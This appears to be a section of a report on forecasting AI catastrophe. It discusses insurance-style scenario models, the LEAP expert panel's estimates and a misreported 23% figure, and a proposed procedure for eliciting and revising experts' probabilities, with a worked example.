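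Carpenter and colleagues think the main problem with AI risk is that nobody has a list of the things that could go wrong, and that analysts tend to expect only the kinds of disaster they have already seen. Writing stories adds scenarios to the list, and underwriting gives those scenarios different weights. The aim isn't to predict the future or to sell insurance.

American terrorism insurance offers a partial precedent. For 2024, the government asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. It specified the amount of explosive, the wind direction and the neighborhoods under the cloud. Insurers can work out what they would owe even though nothing like this has ever happened. But they didn't have to estimate how likely the attack was, which is the part of the underwriters' job that people argue about for AI catastrophe.

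Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance formula for the total loss up to time t:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + ... + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of disasters by then, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If disasters happen at an average rate of λ per year, the expected total is λ × t × the average loss. Adding up losses makes little sense for extinction, which can happen only once, but the rate is still useful. The chance of at least one disaster in t years is

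1 − e^(−λt),

so a rate of 0.1% a year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100 gives a 7.1% chance. This simple version assumes that the rate never changes, which is a poor assumption for AI. Carpenter and colleagues go on to consider risks that emerge or change over time.

Their model divides catastrophes into those that have already happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies only on history leaves out the last two categories. Each round of scenario writing moves some events from the unimagined category to the imagined one, where the underwriters can put a rate on them. Under the model's assumptions about costs, this process gives better estimates than relying on history alone.

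The improvement depends on how much the stories inflate the underwriters' estimates. Suppose, as an invented example, that serious AI disasters of all kinds would happen six times a century on average: two of kinds already seen, three of kinds a good writer could imagine, and one of a kind nobody would think of. An analyst who relies on history estimates two, which is four too few. If the underwriters judge the probabilities correctly, the new process gives five. If the stories inflate their estimate for the imagined disasters by 58%, as in Tetlock's Canadian exercise, the process gives 6.7, which is still much closer to six than two is. But if that estimate is more than about 2.7 times the true figure, the process does worse than history alone, because its total is more than four too many.

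Carpenter and colleagues expect the procedure to reduce both exaggerated fears and complacency. They want writers and underwriters to stay independent of each other, so that pride in a story doesn't affect the estimate of its probability. They also think underwriters can give less weight to implausible stories if writers detail the causes and what might limit the damage.

Having underwriters judge scenarios they didn't write is a good idea, but it solves only part of the problem. The physicians in Tel Aviv hadn't written the outcomes they judged, and they still overestimated them. An underwriter who reads a vivid story has to imagine it too. More detail could help by giving the underwriter more steps to check, but Tetlock found that it made the overestimates worse. Underwriters may resist this better than political experts because they spend their careers on rare disasters, but most of those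 disasters have happened before.

Insurers already do exercises like the one about Atlanta. But the advantages Carpenter and colleagues claim for their procedure come from analyzing a mathematical model, and nobody appears to have tested whether the full procedure improves estimates of AI catastrophes. A trial could use smaller AI accidents, which happen often enough to settle some of the questions within a few years.

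### Scenarios of AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's scenarios describe how capable AI becomes but not how a catastrophe would happen. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, the institute's panel, whose members periodically answer new sets of questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the ninth set, which went out between 19 May and 10 June 2026. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Panelists estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in each scenario. The table shows the experts' medians.

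| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A catastrophe here means over a tenth of the world's population dying within five years. That includes disasters with billions of survivors and leaves out a permanent loss of control in which few people die, so these aren't estimates of AI catastrophe as this report defines it.

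The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share was about 30%. The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%.

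The fivefold difference between the estimates for slow and rapid progress helps separate two disagreements. Two experts' overall estimates may differ only because one expects faster progress, or because they disagree about how dangerous a very capable AI would be. The panelists' written reasons show the second kind of disagreement, over whether smaller disasters would lead to new protections before one killed a tenth of humanity. But people who estimate the risk for slow and rapid progress side by side may feel they ought to give different answers, which could exaggerate the gap.

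To get an overall estimate from the scenarios, an expert has to weight each one by its probability. Suppose she gives slow progress 20%, moderate progress 50% and rapid progress 30%, and puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2%, 5% and 10% respectively. Her overall estimate is

0.2 × 2% + 0.5 × 5% + 0.3 × 10% = 5.9%.

### When 23% was not a probability

LEAP's panelists hadn't estimated the probability of rapid progress by 2030, although the institute reported in 2025 that the average expert put it at 23%. Readers soon noticed the discrepancy.

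The first problem was that panelists had to judge which of three scenarios would best match reality. They had no option for progress slower than the slow scenario or faster than the rapid one. A world can match the rapid scenario better than the other two without containing everything it describes, so the chance that the scenario is the best match may be much higher than the chance that it comes true. The institute agreed to add this qualification.

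The second, more serious problem was that LEAP had asked what percentage of its panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. An expected share of the vote is different from a probability, and a candidate who is likely to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. Suppose one panelist thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, and expects 86% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 16% if it doesn't. Another gives it a 25% chance, and expects 80% and 4%. On average, both should expect 23% of the panel to choose it (0.1 × 86% + 0.9 × 16%, and 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4%), even though the second panelist thinks rapid progress is two and a half times as likely as the first does.

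The institute sensibly asked about votes, because people in 2030 may disagree about how fast AI has progressed, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. However, at least one panelist later said he had given a probability instead of an expected vote, and others probably did the same, so nobody can recover what the average expert believed. A better survey would ask for both the probability and the expected vote.

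titotal, who tested the chess comparison, helped persuade the institute to correct the report. A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, records the new wording, by which the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that AI most closely resembles the rapid scenario. It was a small change to one question out of 18, but an analyst who had put the old figure into the calculation above would have used an expected share of votes as a probability.

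Scenarios can also go out of date. In the slow-progress scenario LEAP used in 2025, scientific breakthroughs in 2030 still come almost entirely from human-run laboratories. If AI produces many such breakthroughs before then, an expert who gave that scenario substantial weight in 2025 should give it less, which would move her overall estimate toward the figure for rapid progress.

### A procedure for estimating AI catastrophe

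The procedure below combines the more promising parts of these methods, but nobody has tested it as a whole. The example follows one invented expert, though an organization would want to consult many experts.

The organizers first fix the outcome and the deadline. Each expert will estimate the chance that, by the end of 2100, AI causes human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control. The organizers also write rules for what counts as "caused by AI", including in hard cases such as a war in which generals follow an AI's advice. The rules are needed because some LEAP panelists thought AI was becoming so involved in every kind of disaster that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. A precise definition may still exclude something people care about, and no definition will anticipate every case.

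The organizers then ask for the overall estimate, before anyone mentions a route. Suppose one expert says 10%, and in a separate session puts the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 90%, so her two answers agree. The organizers need the first figure to tell later whether the scenarios changed her mind, but she may adjust her later answers to fit it. They can check for this by having a randomly chosen half of the experts skip this step and judge the routes first.

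Next, other people write the scenarios. One writer describes routes to catastrophe and another describes routes to safety. Their accounts are the same length, and they have equal time and access to specialists. They agree on an order for the routes and assign any future that fits more than one route to the first it fits, so that no future is counted twice.

Describing safety and catastrophe with equal effort is harder than it sounds. Safety can consist of decades in which nothing terrible happens, which makes a dull story, and Tetlock's experts inflated the probability of change more than that of the status quo. If one outcome really is far more likely, giving both the same attention may also make the less likely one seem more probable than it is. Equal effort is still better than the usual practice of describing only the catastrophe.

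The expert then judges each route separately, including a catch-all on each side. She didn't write any of the scenarios, so she has no pride in them. Her estimates are in the middle column.

| Route | Judged separately | After the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered disease | 3% | 2% |
| War between states using AI | 2% | 1% |
| People gradually hand over control | 7% | 6% |
| Catastrophe by some other route | 3% | 3% |
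| *All routes to catastrophe* | *15%* | *12%* |
| AI progress stalls or governments stop it | 25% | 22% |
| Researchers make AI systems reliably safe | 45% | 33% |
| People contain the systems that aren't safe | 40% | 27% |
| Safety for some other reason | 10% | 6% |
| *All routes to safety* | *120%* | *88%* |
| Total | 135% | 100% |

Judging routes separately invites the mistake Tetlock found, and she has made it, since her estimates total 135%. She may also have given the catch-alls too little probability, as the mechanics did with the shortened car diagram. Small probabilities are hard to judge anyway, and most people have no clear sense of the difference between 2% and 3%. The separate estimates are therefore useful for finding disagreements with her first figure, but nobody should report their total as the answer.

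Her estimates for the catastrophe routes add up to 15%, compared with her first estimate of 10%. Dividing everything by 1.35 would reduce the 15% to 11.1%, but that assumes she exaggerated every route in the same proportion, and she may not have.

The organizers ask her what she learned. She says the disease story was gripping but contained nothing she didn't know, so she returns that route to 2%, the amount she thinks it contributed to her original 10%. She returns war to 1% for the same reason. But the story about handing over control changed her mind. She had assumed that people could always take back a decision they had given to an AI, and the writer persuaded her that they might lose the skills to do so. She raises that route from 4% to 6%. She then lowers the probabilities of the safe routes until the total is 100%, and her new estimate of catastrophe is 12%.

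A safety story could just as easily have lowered her estimate. If the writer had told her about a way of monitoring AI systems that she hadn't considered, she might have ended at 8%.

This step's weakness is that it relies on her knowing what her first estimate included. If her 10% was too low because she had forgotten a route, returning to it would restore the mistake. Having a second person question her would help, as long as that person doesn't know which answer the organizers hope for.

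Finally, experts should record both overall estimates and the reason for any change, for example "10%, then 12%, because people may lose the skills needed to take back control." A written record is more reliable than memory. Collins notes that many of Tetlock's experts later claimed to have given what happened a higher probability than they had. Writing down the reason also lets other experts object to it. However, people can invent a respectable reason for a change that a vivid story caused, and readers of the published record can quote whichever number suits them.

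Attaching short-term questions to the reasons can make them easier to check. In Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020), an interview with Peter Scoblic, the interviewer describes Scoblic and Tetlock's idea of turning each scenario into a cluster of questions that forecasters can test. For the route in which people hand over control, one question might be whether any large bank will let an AI approve major loans without a human signature by the end of 2028. Another might be whether a company that has given such decisions to an AI can take them back when it tries. If several companies do so easily, the expert has a reason to lower her 6%, and she should say in advance by how much.
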